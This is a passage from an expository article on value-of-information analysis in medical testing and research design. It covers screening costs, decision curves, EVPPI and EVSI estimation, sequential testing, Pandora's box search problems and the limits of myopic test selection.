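Screening is done on people without symptoms, very few of whom have the disease, so repeating a cheap test can become extremely expensive. The standard example is "What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?", a 1975 paper by Duncan Neuhauser and Ann Lewicki. The stool guaiac test detects hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended six tests per person.

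Baker (1999) reworks the paper's figures in a university lecture, *Cost-effectiveness analysis*. Out of 10,000 people, 72 have cancer. Each test detects 11 in 12 of the cancers not yet found, and about 3% of healthy people test positive. Anyone who tests positive leaves the sequence and has a barium enema, an X-ray of the bowel. The costs include this X-ray.

| Number of tests | Cancers found by the last test | Total cost | Average cost per cancer | Cost per extra cancer |
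|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | \$77,550 | \$1,175 | \$1,175 |
| 2 | 5.5 | \$107,756 | \$1,507 | \$5,492 |
| 3 | 0.458 | \$130,283 | \$1,811 | \$49,150 |
| 4 | 0.038 | \$148,217 | \$2,059 | \$469,545 |
| 5 | 0.003 | \$163,255 | \$2,267 | \$4,724,666 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | \$175,749 | \$2,441 | \$47,104,652 |

A programme of six tests costs an average of \$2,441 per cancer found, but this average is low because the first test finds nearly all the cancers. The sixth test adds \$12,494 for every 10,000 people screened and finds about one more cancer for every 38 million people, so each extra cancer costs \$47 million.

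The testing threshold explains why the later tests achieve so little. A person's chance of cancer falls from 0.72% before the first test to about 1 in 30 million after five negative results, far below any plausible testing threshold. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number of tests after the paper appeared.

The \$47 million figure is much less certain than the lesson. Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed it in *The sixth stool guaiac test: \$47 Million that never was*. In the same journal issue, Gatsonis (1990), in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, called for everyone to "move on to new grounds".

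The figure of \$47 million per extra cancer depends heavily on its assumptions. If each test found only half of the remaining cancers, the sixth would find 72/64, or about 1.1, at around \$11,000 per cancer. The calculation also assumes that a cancer missed once is as likely as any other to be found by the next test. If the missed cancers are instead ones that do not bleed, every test after the first finds nothing. The true cost per extra cancer could therefore be thousands of times lower than \$47 million, or higher without limit. In either case, the cost of the sixth test has to be compared with what that test finds.

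People still used averages. In *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005) re-examined a 1999 Australian analysis that had judged several screening programmes cost-effective because each cost less than about A\$65,000 per year of life gained, compared with existing practice. A colonoscopy every ten years was well below that threshold, at A\$44,438. But under the same assumptions, a barium enema every five years would cost A\$17 million less in total than the colonoscopy programme and gain 53 more years of life. The barium enema is therefore the better choice of the two, but comparing each programme only with existing practice conceals this.

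More recent work on bowel screening varies the test as well as the schedule. Developers are still improving blood tests, and *Characteristics of a cost-effective blood test for colorectal cancer screening* examines how good and how cheap one would need to be to match colonoscopy or a modern stool test. Its 900 scenarios cover three sensitivities for cancer from 74% to 92%, five sensitivities for advanced adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) from 10% to 50%, three screening intervals and twenty prices from \$25 to \$500. At the lowest adenoma sensitivity, the test would flag 10% of people with these growths, which equals the false-positive rate that American insurance rules allow. A test with that false-positive rate would carry no information about adenomas, and could help only by finding cancers that had already developed.

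### Net benefit and decision curves

A prediction model that gives each patient a risk score is a kind of test. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the treatment threshold to evaluate such models.

A doctor who treats everyone whose risk exceeds $p_t$ has implicitly said how bad a false positive is. At the threshold, $p_t B = (1-p_t)C$, so $C/B = p_t/(1-p_t)$. Someone who prescribes statins at a 10% risk of heart disease, for example, considers one useful prescription worth nine useless ones. That ratio allows false positives to be subtracted from true positives:

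$$\text{net benefit} = \text{TP} - \text{FP}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where TP and FP are the shares of all patients who are true positives and false positives. Net benefit is the expected gain over treating nobody, divided by $B$, so its unit is true positives per patient.

In the disease example the threshold is 1/7, so a false positive subtracts one sixth as much as a true positive adds. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8/6, or 0.067, and following the test has a net benefit of 0.18 − 0.16/6, or 0.153. The difference is 0.087 true positives per patient. Each true positive is worth 60 units, so the difference is worth 5.2, which is the value of information found earlier. The advantage of a test or model over the better of "treat everyone" and "treat nobody" is therefore its value of information, measured in true positives per patient. The cost of the test must be subtracted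 separately, and a cost of 2 is equivalent to 0.033 true positives per patient.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, because doctors and patients disagree about how much a false positive matters. For the example's test at a prevalence of 20%, a few points on the curve are:

| Treatment threshold | Treat everyone | Follow the test | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0 |
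| 10% | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.143 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.000 | −0.060 | 0 |

The test is the best choice for doctors whose treatment thresholds lie between 3% and 53%, the probabilities of disease after a negative and a positive result. A doctor with a threshold outside that range would act the same way whatever the result. Pauker and Kassirer fixed the treatment threshold to work out which patients to test, while a decision curve is drawn for a fixed group of patients and shows which doctors would benefit from the test. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest relabelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since many readers misunderstand the usual labels.

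The usual statistics for prediction models are not enough to decide whether to use one. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals and tests for that method, gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, giving a man with cancer a higher score than a man without it 67% of the time, against 61% for the other. But its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, which matters to a doctor who treats patients above a given probability. Net benefit measures the harm from poor ranking and from inaccurate probabilities in the same unit.

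### What a study is worth

All these calculations treated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence as known. These values have to be estimated from studies, which cost money and are observations too. The unknown state is now a set of parameters, such as the test's sensitivity, and a study's result helps to choose a policy for every future patient rather than a treatment for one.

Suppose a health service has many patients like the one in the example, and the test costs 5, so testing is better than treating everyone by only 0.2 per patient. Its experts think the sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, and the specificity is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The averages are still 90% and 80%, so the service should test. But if the sensitivity is 80%, treating everyone would be better by 1.0 per patient.

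The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning some of the parameters exactly while the others remain uncertain. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters that a study would reveal, $\psi$ for the rest, and $\text{NB}_t$ for the payoff of policy $t$, then

$$\text{EVPPI}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\Big[\max_t \mathbb{E}_{\psi\mid\phi}\,\text{NB}_t(\phi,\psi)\Big] - \max_t \mathbb{E}\,\text{NB}_t(\phi,\psi).$$

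Learning the sensitivity is worth 0.5 per patient, because half the time the service would switch policy and gain 1.0. Learning the specificity alone is worth 0.3. Learning both is still worth 0.5, because once the service knows the sensitivity, neither value of the specificity would change its choice. The service should therefore not pay for a study of the specificity as well.

A parameter can therefore be very uncertain and still not deserve a study. The value also depends on how many people the decision affects. With $N_t$ patients in year $t$, a discount rate $r$ and a decision that stays relevant for $T$ years,

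$$\text{population EVPI} = \text{EVPI}\times\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At 0.5 units per patient, with 10,000 patients a year for ten years and no discounting, any study of this test could be worth at most 50,000 units. For a rare disease with the same figures per patient, the total might be too small to justify any research. The total also depends heavily on the guess about the time horizon $T$, because a better test may arrive in year three.

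Real studies are finite, so the next step is the EVSI. Suppose researchers give the test to $n$ people who are known to have the disease. If it misses even one of them, the sensitivity must be 80%, and the service should switch to treating everyone. A sensitivity of 80% has a probability of one half and would then produce at least one miss with probability $1-0.8^n$, so the study is worth

$$\text{EVSI}(n) = 0.5\,(1-0.8^n)$$

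per future patient. That comes to 0.10 for one participant, 0.34 for five, 0.45 for ten and 0.49 for twenty, approaching the EVPPI of 0.5. For 100,000 patients, the $n$th participant adds $10{,}000 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$ units. If each participant costs 100 units, the service should recruit 21 people, because the 21st adds about 115 units and the 22nd would add only 92. Conventional sample-size formulas ask how many people a study needs to reach statistical significance. They take no account of how many patients will benefit or what a wrong decision would cost.

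"The Irrelevance of Inference", a 1999 paper by the health economist Karl Claxton, argues that a health service should adopt whichever option has the highest expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, since keeping the older option would mean choosing something worse on average. Uncertainty matters for a separate decision about whether to pay for more research. The two decisions can be made separately only if adopting the option now leaves the service free to do the study and to reverse course later. This condition fails if a hospital has already bought scanners for the new option, or if nobody will join a trial because the treatment is freely available.

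In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published two good-practice reports on value-of-information analysis. The first introduces its use in research decisions, and the second covers methods for computing it.

### From nested simulation to regression

The example had four combinations of parameters, but a real health-economic model may have dozens of uncertain inputs and no simple formula. Analysts therefore use a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which they draw a random value for every input, run the model to get the net benefit of each policy, and repeat this thousands of times. They can then calculate the EVPI directly from these runs. It is the net benefit of the best policy in each run, averaged across runs, minus the average net benefit of the policy that is best overall.

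EVPPI is harder to compute because it has an average inside the maximum. For each possible value of $\phi$, the analyst has to hold $\phi$ fixed and run the model many times with different values of $\psi$. With 10,000 values of $\phi$ and 10,000 runs for each, that is 100 million runs, or nearly four months at a tenth of a second per run. Using fewer inner runs biases the estimate upward, because the averages become noisy and the highest one tends to be too high by chance.

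Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan found a way around the inner runs in 2014. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) sets out the method:

1. Take the runs from an ordinary probabilistic sensitivity analysis, numbered $s = 1,\dots,S$.
2. For each policy $t$, fit a flexible curve $g_t$ that predicts the net benefit in each run from the value of $\phi$ alone.
3. Read off each policy's fitted value in each run. Take the highest fitted value in every run and average these over all the runs. Then subtract the average fitted value of the single policy that does best overall. The difference is the estimated EVPPI.

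The method works because each run's net benefit equals the average the analyst wants, $\mathbb{E}_{\psi\mid\phi}\,\text{NB}_t$, plus a deviation caused by that run's value of $\psi$. The deviations average to zero, so regression can treat them as noise. In the example, an analyst would plot the advantage of testing over treating everyone against the sensitivity. The points would scatter because the specificity varies, but a fitted line would pass through −1.0 at a sensitivity of 80% and 1.4 at 100%. Averaging the gain from choosing the better policy at each end gives the EVPPI of 0.5. The 10,000 runs would take 17 minutes.

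The result depends on the fitted curve, which can be too stiff to capture real differences or so flexible that it fits noise, which is then counted as information. *Value of Information* (2017) describes how to calculate a standard error by simulating other plausible values for the regression's coefficients. Strong and colleagues provided two kinds of regression. Generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves, are fast but become awkward when $\phi$ contains many parameters. Gaussian processes handle many parameters better but can be very slow. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) speeds up Gaussian processes with techniques that statisticians developed for maps, treating net benefit as if it varied over a landscape.

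Regression also works when the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than choose between policies. If the loss is squared error, the value of learning an input is the expected reduction in the variance of the output. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) calculates this in a few lines of code by regressing the output on the input and subtracting the average squared residual from the output's total variance.

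EVSI requires an extra step, because each imaginary study produces data and the analyst has to work out what everyone would believe after seeing them. A simple approach is to simulate one data set for each run, reduce it to a summary such as the number of missed cases, and regress net benefit on that summary. Other methods reuse the EVPPI regression. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) compares four methods, two of which (moment matching and importance sampling) need the conditional averages $\mathbb{E}_{\psi\mid\phi}\,\text{NB}_t$ as an input. Moment matching starts with the spread of those averages, which is how far beliefs would move if the study were infinitely large, and shrinks it to what a study of the planned size would produce. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) extends moment matching so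 that one analysis covers many sample sizes, and recommends always calculating the EVPPI first. A study that costs more than the EVPPI for $\phi$ is not worth funding, whatever its design.

*Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (2024) continues the work on faster methods by combining splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simpler pieces, with a bell-curve approximation of how the data would shift beliefs.

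### Validating a risk model

Hospitals often want to use a risk model developed on patients elsewhere. Before relying on it, they can validate it by checking its predictions against outcomes in a local sample. They can use EVSI to choose the sample size, with net benefit as the payoff.

This work began with *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022), which defined the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for a newly developed model as the expected gain in net benefit from using the correct risks instead of the model's predictions. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then considered existing models that need checking in a new population. The question there is narrower because the hospital will not improve the model and only has to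 choose between using it, treating everyone and treating nobody.

*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) calculates what a validation study of a given size is worth. Its fastest method describes current knowledge of the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity with three separate beta distributions, a family of curves for unknown proportions. The method draws a "true" value from each distribution and simulates the counts that a study would find. It updates the three estimates, which takes only addition and division, and picks the policy that now looks best. It then records that policy's net benefit under the "true" values. Averaging over many repetitions and subtracting the expected net benefit of the policy that looks best without the study gives the EVSI. No inner simulation is necessary, because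 a beta distribution updated with counts is another beta distribution.

They applied their methods to a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack. They had built the model from the non-American patients in a clinical trial and proposed to validate it for the United States. With a treatment threshold of 2%, a validation sample of 1,000 patients was worth 0.00101 true positives per future patient. Multiplied by the number of heart attacks in the United States, that comes to 806 extra true positives a year. At this threshold one true positive offsets 49 false positives, so the gain is equivalent to 39,500 fewer false positives a year. Samples of more than 4,000 added little because the EVSI was close to its maximum.

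These figures are the benefit before subtracting the study's cost, and they assume that American doctors would follow whichever policy the results supported. They also account only for error from the sample's limited size. If all 1,000 patients came from a few university hospitals, the results could strongly support a policy that is wrong for patients elsewhere, and a larger sample from the same hospitals would not help.

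## Planning a sequence of observations

In the threshold model, the doctor runs one test and then must make a final decision. A real doctor who is still unsure after the first test can order another, which changes the value of the first. In the earlier comparison, for example, one run of test A was worth nothing to the doctor, but two runs together were worth 1.8.

Decision analysts call a valuation myopic if it treats each observation as the last one before the decision. The VOI of a single test, as defined so far, is myopic. A non-myopic valuation also includes the value of later observations that a result may make worthwhile.

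### Working backwards

Write $b$ for the decision maker's current belief and $V_k(b)$ for the expected payoff of the best plan that makes at most $k$ more observations. With none left, the only thing to do is act, so $V_0(b)$ is simply $V_{\text{now}}$ for the belief $b$. With $k$ left, the decision maker can stop now, or pay $c_j$ for some observation $j$ and continue in the best way from whatever belief the result produces:

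$$V_k(b) = \max\Big\{V_0(b),\ \max_j\Big[-c_j + \sum_z p_j(z\mid b)\,V_{k-1}(b_{j,z})\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $p_j(z\mid b)$ is the probability that observation $j$ gives result $z$, and $b_{j,z}$ is the belief after that result. If each observation can be made only once, the value also depends on which ones remain. For $k=1$, the formula reduces to the familiar rule of making an observation if its net value is positive.

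The calculation starts from the last possible observation and works back to the present. It produces a policy, which specifies for every belief whether to stop and, if not, what to observe next. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick computed solutions this way in 1949, anticipating the dynamic programming that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Aronsson and colleagues write the same recursion for features and labels.

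### Running the same test again

Return to the patient with a 20% chance of disease, and suppose that the doctor may run the test twice, at a cost of 0.5 per run. Suppose also that the two runs are conditionally independent, which means that once the patient's true state is fixed, an error in one run makes an error in the other no more likely. If the doctor ran the test twice on 100 such patients, the expected counts would be:

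| First result, second result | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 16.2 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Positive, negative | 1.8 | 12.8 | 12.3% |
| Negative, positive | 1.8 | 12.8 | 12.3% |
| Negative, negative | 0.2 | 51.2 | 0.4% |

After a negative first result, the doctor should stop. Even a positive second result would leave the probability at 12.3%, below the treatment threshold of 14.3%, so the second run could not change the decision.

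After a positive first result, the probability of disease is 53% and the doctor would treat. A negative second result would lower it to 12.3%, and the doctor would not treat. Of every 100 patients, 34 test positive on the first test. Retesting them would spare 12.8 healthy patients a loss of 10 each, but 1.8 sick patients would lose 60 each. The net gain is 20 units, or 0.588 per patient retested, and subtracting the second test's cost of 0.5 leaves 0.088. Since only 34% of patients are retested, the option to retest adds 0.03 per patient overall and raises the expected payoff from −11.30 to −11.27.

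That gain is tiny because 12.3% is only just below the threshold. A patient with one positive and one negative result is therefore a very good candidate for a third run, which would move the probability to 39% or 1.7% and is worth 4.9. Allowing a third run also makes the second much more valuable, since it can lead to the third. After a positive first result, the second run's net value rises from 0.088 to 2.0. After a negative first result, the second run was worth nothing when it had to be the last, but it now has a net value of 0.47.

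If the doctor can run the test up to three times, the best plan is to run it twice, run it a third time if the results disagree, and follow the majority. The expected payoff is −10.3.

If each run costs 2, the first test is still worth doing, but retesting is not, no matter how many retests the doctor is allowed. The gains also depend on the results being conditionally independent. If some patients have a harmless substance in their blood that always produces a positive result, a second run will repeat the false positive.

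### Wald's test

If the doctor can repeat the test without limit, the recursion has no last step to start from. The problem is still solvable because the results so far matter only through one number, the probability of disease.

Wald's solution, the sequential probability ratio test, uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the patient is sick, divided by their probability if the patient is healthy. In the example, a sick patient is 4.5 times as likely as a healthy one to test positive, so each positive result multiplies the ratio by 4.5. Each negative result divides it by 8. The doctor keeps testing while the ratio is between a lower and an upper limit, and acts once it reaches either.

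Wald set the limits from the tolerable error rates. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of treating a healthy patient and $\beta$ that of missing a sick one, the limits are approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 1/19 and 19. Two positive results give a likelihood ratio of about 20 and two negative results give 1/64, so either pair ends the testing. One of each gives 0.56, so the doctor tests again. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other procedure with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the patient is sick or healthy.

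*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, which replaced tolerable error rates with explicit costs, gives the best limits for a choice between two actions. The reason there are just two limits is easiest to see on a graph, with the probability of disease along the bottom and expected payoff up the side:

1. Any complete plan for testing and acting has an expected payoff that is a straight line on this graph, because it is an average of the plan's payoff for sick patients and its payoff for healthy ones.
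2. The value of the best plan is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph curves upwards or is straight, like Ramsey's.
3. "Treat now" is one of the lines. An upward curve that never falls below a line can touch it only along one unbroken stretch. That stretch includes 100%, where there is nothing left to learn.
4. In the same way, "do not treat" is best along one stretch that includes 0%. If further testing is worthwhile anywhere, it is between the two stretches.

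Every run costs the same and more are always available, so the number of runs already made does not affect the remaining problem, and the limits stay the same from one run to the next. The odds of disease are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so limits on the probability of disease are also limits on that ratio. The result is Wald's test, with error rates that follow from the costs.

If each run of the test costs 0.5, the doctor in the example should keep testing while the probability of disease is between about 1.5% and 90%. The expected payoff is then about −9.9, compared with −10.3 for the best of three and −8 for perfect information. If the number of runs is capped, the limits move closer together as the runs are used up. This is why a second run was worthwhile for a patient with a 3% probability of disease only if a third was available.

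The doctor's reason for stopping does not affect the choice of treatment. A patient at 84% should get the same treatment whether the doctor planned exactly two runs or stopped because the results looked convincing. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, derives this from the likelihood. The probability of stopping depends only on the data already seen, so it multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every possible state and cancels out.

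### Weitzman's reservation values

In another solvable case, the decision maker will finally choose one of several options, each with its own unknown payoff. Suppose a firm can develop two technologies but will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. The example comes from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), where it also includes delays and interest.

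The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, saves more on average and carries less risk. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out that if the firm began with alpha, it would go on to develop omega whatever it found. It would therefore always spend 35. If it begins with omega, it has a 20% chance of finding the 240 and saving the 15 that alpha would have cost. The expected profit is 78 if the firm starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha.

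Weitzman describes the options as closed boxes that a searcher, Pandora, can pay to open. Each box $i$ has a cost $c_i$, a prize $x_i$ that is independent of the others, and a reservation value $w_i$ that solves

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - w_i,\,0)\big].$$

The reservation value $w_i$ of box $i$ is the prize in hand at which a searcher would be indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. Alpha's reservation value is 70, since $0.5\times(100-70)=15$. Omega's is 140, since $0.2\times(240-140)=20$. The optimal policy opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops as soon as the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

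Each reservation value is calculated myopically from one box, yet the policy is optimal over the whole search. The reservation value does not depend on how bad a disappointing prize would be, because the reason to open a box early is the chance of ending the search. If alpha's lower saving were 10 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70. Boxes with a small chance of a large prize therefore tend to come first.

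Weitzman's proof is long, but Robert Kleinberg, Bo Waggoner and Glen Weyl found a much shorter one in 2016. By the definition of $w_i$, the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds $w_i$. So, on average, it makes no difference if the searcher opens boxes for free but pays back any excess over $w_i$ from every box opened. Paying back the excess only from the box finally taken would be at least as good, and would leave the searcher with the smaller of $x_i$ and $w_i$. No policy can therefore earn more on average than

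$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \min(x_i, w_i)\Big].$$

Weitzman's rule earns exactly this much, because it always takes a box whose prize exceeds its reservation value. For the firm, the larger of the two capped savings is 140 with probability 20%, 70 with probability 40%, and 55 with probability 40%, which averages 78 as before.

The rule depends heavily on its assumptions, and Weitzman warned that it "does not readily generalize". If the firm could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 on its own, over omega, which is worth 28. Correlated prizes are a more serious problem, because opening one box then changes what the searcher expects from the others. The rule therefore does not apply to most medical testing, where several tests bear on the same disease.

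### Choosing without looking

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it, whereas the doctor can treat a patient without testing first. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows how much difference this option makes, using the example of a student who has been admitted to several schools and can visit each one at a cost of 0.25 before choosing.

School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. Each visit costs 0.25, which gives A a reservation value of 4 and B a reservation value of 2.5. A student who had to visit a school before enrolling should therefore visit A first, but one who can enrol without visiting should start with B. If B is worth 0, the student enrols at A without a visit and saves 0.25. If B is worth 3, the student should visit A too, because it may be worth 5. The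 expected payoff is 2.63, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first.

Now add a school C, which is worth 10 with a probability of 5%, 1.8 with a probability of about 28%, and otherwise nothing. The student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If C is worth nothing, the student should visit B next, as before. If C is worth 1.8, the student should visit A next, because C is then a useful fallback if A turns out to be worth 1 and B worth 0, and the student would never use it after visiting B first. (Doval uses 1.5 instead of 1.8, which makes it equally good to visit A or B next.) Because the best order of A and B depends on what C is worth, no ranking made in advance, such as Weitzman's index, can give the best policy.

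Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best policy for this kind of search is NP-hard. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other well-known problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. One of these is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and Fu and colleagues show how to convert any such list into a set of boxes. Their boxes need only three possible prizes, but the problem is easy when the only prizes are 0 and 1.

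The best policy nevertheless has a simple form, as Beyhaghi and Cai also found in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022). The searcher picks one box as a fallback and opens others in a fixed order, taking the fallback unopened if none of them is good enough. Once a prize is good enough, the searcher gives up the option of taking any box unopened and follows Weitzman's rule for the rest. The right order for the first phase is hard to find.

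Good approximations are much easier to find. Two crude policies are to follow Weitzman's rule and to take the box with the highest average value without opening it. The better of the two always earns at least half of the best possible payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai show that, with $n$ boxes, at least one of $n+1$ simple policies earns 80% or more. Each of these policies fixes in advance the order of opening and which box, if any, to take unopened. Both papers also give methods that come as close to the optimum as the searcher likes. Their running time grows manageably with the number of boxes but steeply with the precision required.

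### How hard the general problem is

A doctor may have several different tests for one disease, rather than a single repeatable test or a set of separate prizes. With $n$ tests that each have two possible results, every test is unused, positive or negative, so the recursion may have to cover $3^n$ situations. That is 59,049 situations for ten tests, which a laptop can handle easily, and about 206 trillion for thirty.

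*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives efficient, exact methods that avoid this growth when the unknowns form a chain, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. Hourly temperatures in a room roughly fit this description. Once a sensor has measured the temperature at noon, the morning's readings don't help predict the afternoon's temperatures. The planner can therefore solve each stretch between two readings separately and combine the solutions. Choosing the best 8 of 24 hours in advance takes about 18,000 evaluations, although there are 735,471 possible sets of hours. The method for plans that adapt to each reading takes more computation but is also efficient.

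Krause and Guestrin tested their methods on DNA sequences, where an expert could label a few positions to help a program locate the edges of certain regions. With six labels, the program's average error was 25% lower when the optimal method chose the positions than when a greedy method chose them one at a time.

They expected such methods to extend from chains to trees, since calculating a probability is easy in both. But the value of information turned out to be far harder to optimise in trees. Their results use some standard classes of problem, which are easiest to explain with a panel of switches connected to a lamp:

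- NP contains questions like "Is there any setting of the switches that lights the lamp?" Finding such a setting may be hard, but anyone can check one by trying it.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains questions like "How many settings light the lamp?" One successful setting does not answer that.
- PP contains questions like "Do more than half of the settings light the lamp?"
- NP^PP contains questions like "Can I set the first ten switches so that the lamp lights for most settings of the other ten?" Here even checking a proposed answer means solving a PP problem.

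A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient method for it would also give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists believe that complete problems for these classes have no efficient method, and that NP^PP is considerably harder than NP.

Choosing observations closely resembles the last question about switches. The decision maker sets the first group of switches by choosing what to observe, and chance sets the second by determining the results. Krause and Guestrin prove that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether some set of observations within a budget reaches a given value, even if the unknowns form a network without loops, called a polytree. The same is true of two chains that influence each other, such as the temperatures in neighbouring rooms.

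Just computing the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete, even in a naive Bayes model, where the observations are independent given the state. The retest example used such a model, but its runs were identical, so only the number of positive results mattered. Twenty identical runs have 21 possible counts of positives, while twenty different tests have about a million combinations of results, each of which may call for a different action. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no efficient method can approximate the value to within any fixed factor unless P = NP.

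These theorems are about the hardest cases as problems grow, so a clinic may still be able to find the best plan for five or ten tests. For larger problems, the usual approach is to choose one observation at a time. Suppose the aim is to reduce entropy, all observations cost the same, and they are conditionally independent given the unknowns. Krause and Guestrin (2012) show in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that adding the most informative observation at each step then produces a set at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as informative as the best set of the same size. No efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP. The guarantee does not extend to the doctor's payoffs, for which a single run of test A was informative but worth nothing.

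## Choosing one observation at a time

A clinic with thirty tests cannot plan for all 206 trillion situations that might arise. It can easily calculate what each test would be worth if the doctor had to act straight after it, though, and the usual shortcut needs nothing more. Decision analysts call it the myopic rule, and computer scientists call it greedy:

1. For each remaining test, calculate the net value of information under the present belief, as if the doctor had to choose a treatment as soon as the result came back.
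2. If no test has a positive net value, stop and take the best action.
3. Otherwise run the test with the highest net value, update the belief by Bayes' rule, and start again.

With thirty tests, this takes at most 465 valuations per patient.

Heckerman and colleagues point out that the procedure contradicts its own assumption. It calculates the value of each test as if the doctor will act after that test, but a doctor who follows the procedure may go on to run five.

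This inconsistency never makes the rule test when stopping would be better, because running a test with positive net value and then acting is better than acting now. But the rule can stop too soon, since a pair of tests might have positive net value even when no single test does. It can also run tests in a wasteful order.

The myopic rule often does almost as well as the best plan. In the example of the patient with a 20% chance of disease, if the doctor can run the test up to three times at 0.5 per run, the rule differs from the best plan only in stopping after a negative first result. Its expected payoff is −10.6, compared with −10.3 for the best plan and −16 for treating without a test. The rule therefore achieves about 94% of the best plan's gain over treating without a test.

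### Early use in medicine

Medical software adopted the rule early. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, describe a program with three parts: a store of medical knowledge, a function that uses it to interpret signs and symptoms, and a function that repeatedly re-evaluates which test to run next. The program weighs the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of further tests and the value of the evidence they could provide. A 1999 commentary, also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, judged that several issues the program raised were still largely unsolved thirty years later, including how to store the medical knowledge.

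Pathfinder, a system that Heckerman, Horvitz and others built in the 1980s to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, also chose each observation myopically, to avoid planning whole sequences of tests.

The evidence that the shortcut was harmless is thin. Heckerman and colleagues cite one study, by Gorry in 1968, in which myopic choice did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. They give no figure for the difference and note that few people had studied the question.

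### Two bits that are useless apart

In other problems the myopic rule misses all the available gain. Suppose two hidden bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and someone has to guess whether they differ (their exclusive-or). A correct guess pays 1, and looking at a bit costs 0.1.

| Bits seen | Chance of a correct guess | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
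| Both | 100% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

One bit alone leaves the chance at exactly 50%, so it is worth nothing, and the myopic rule guesses immediately for a payoff of 0.5. The best plan looks at both bits and earns 0.8. Once one bit is known, the other is worth 0.5, but the myopic rule never looks at a first bit, however low the price.

The rule also fails when the bits are less evenly balanced. If each bit is 1 with probability 60%, the bits match 52% of the time, and seeing one of them raises the chance of a correct guess to 60%. This gain of 0.08 is less than the price of 0.1, so the rule stops at 0.52 instead of earning 0.8 by observing both bits.

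The myopic rule can also fail without an exclusive-or. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kalagnanam and Henrion that the rule is optimal if utility is linear and the hypotheses and the evidence are deterministically related. Those two conditions cannot be sufficient on their own. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, naming the right one pays 1, and each of two tests halves the list at a cost of 0.3. One test raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%, a gain of 0.25, which is less than its cost. Following the rule therefore means guessing immediately, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Running both tests identifies the fault and yields 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

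### Valuing several tests together

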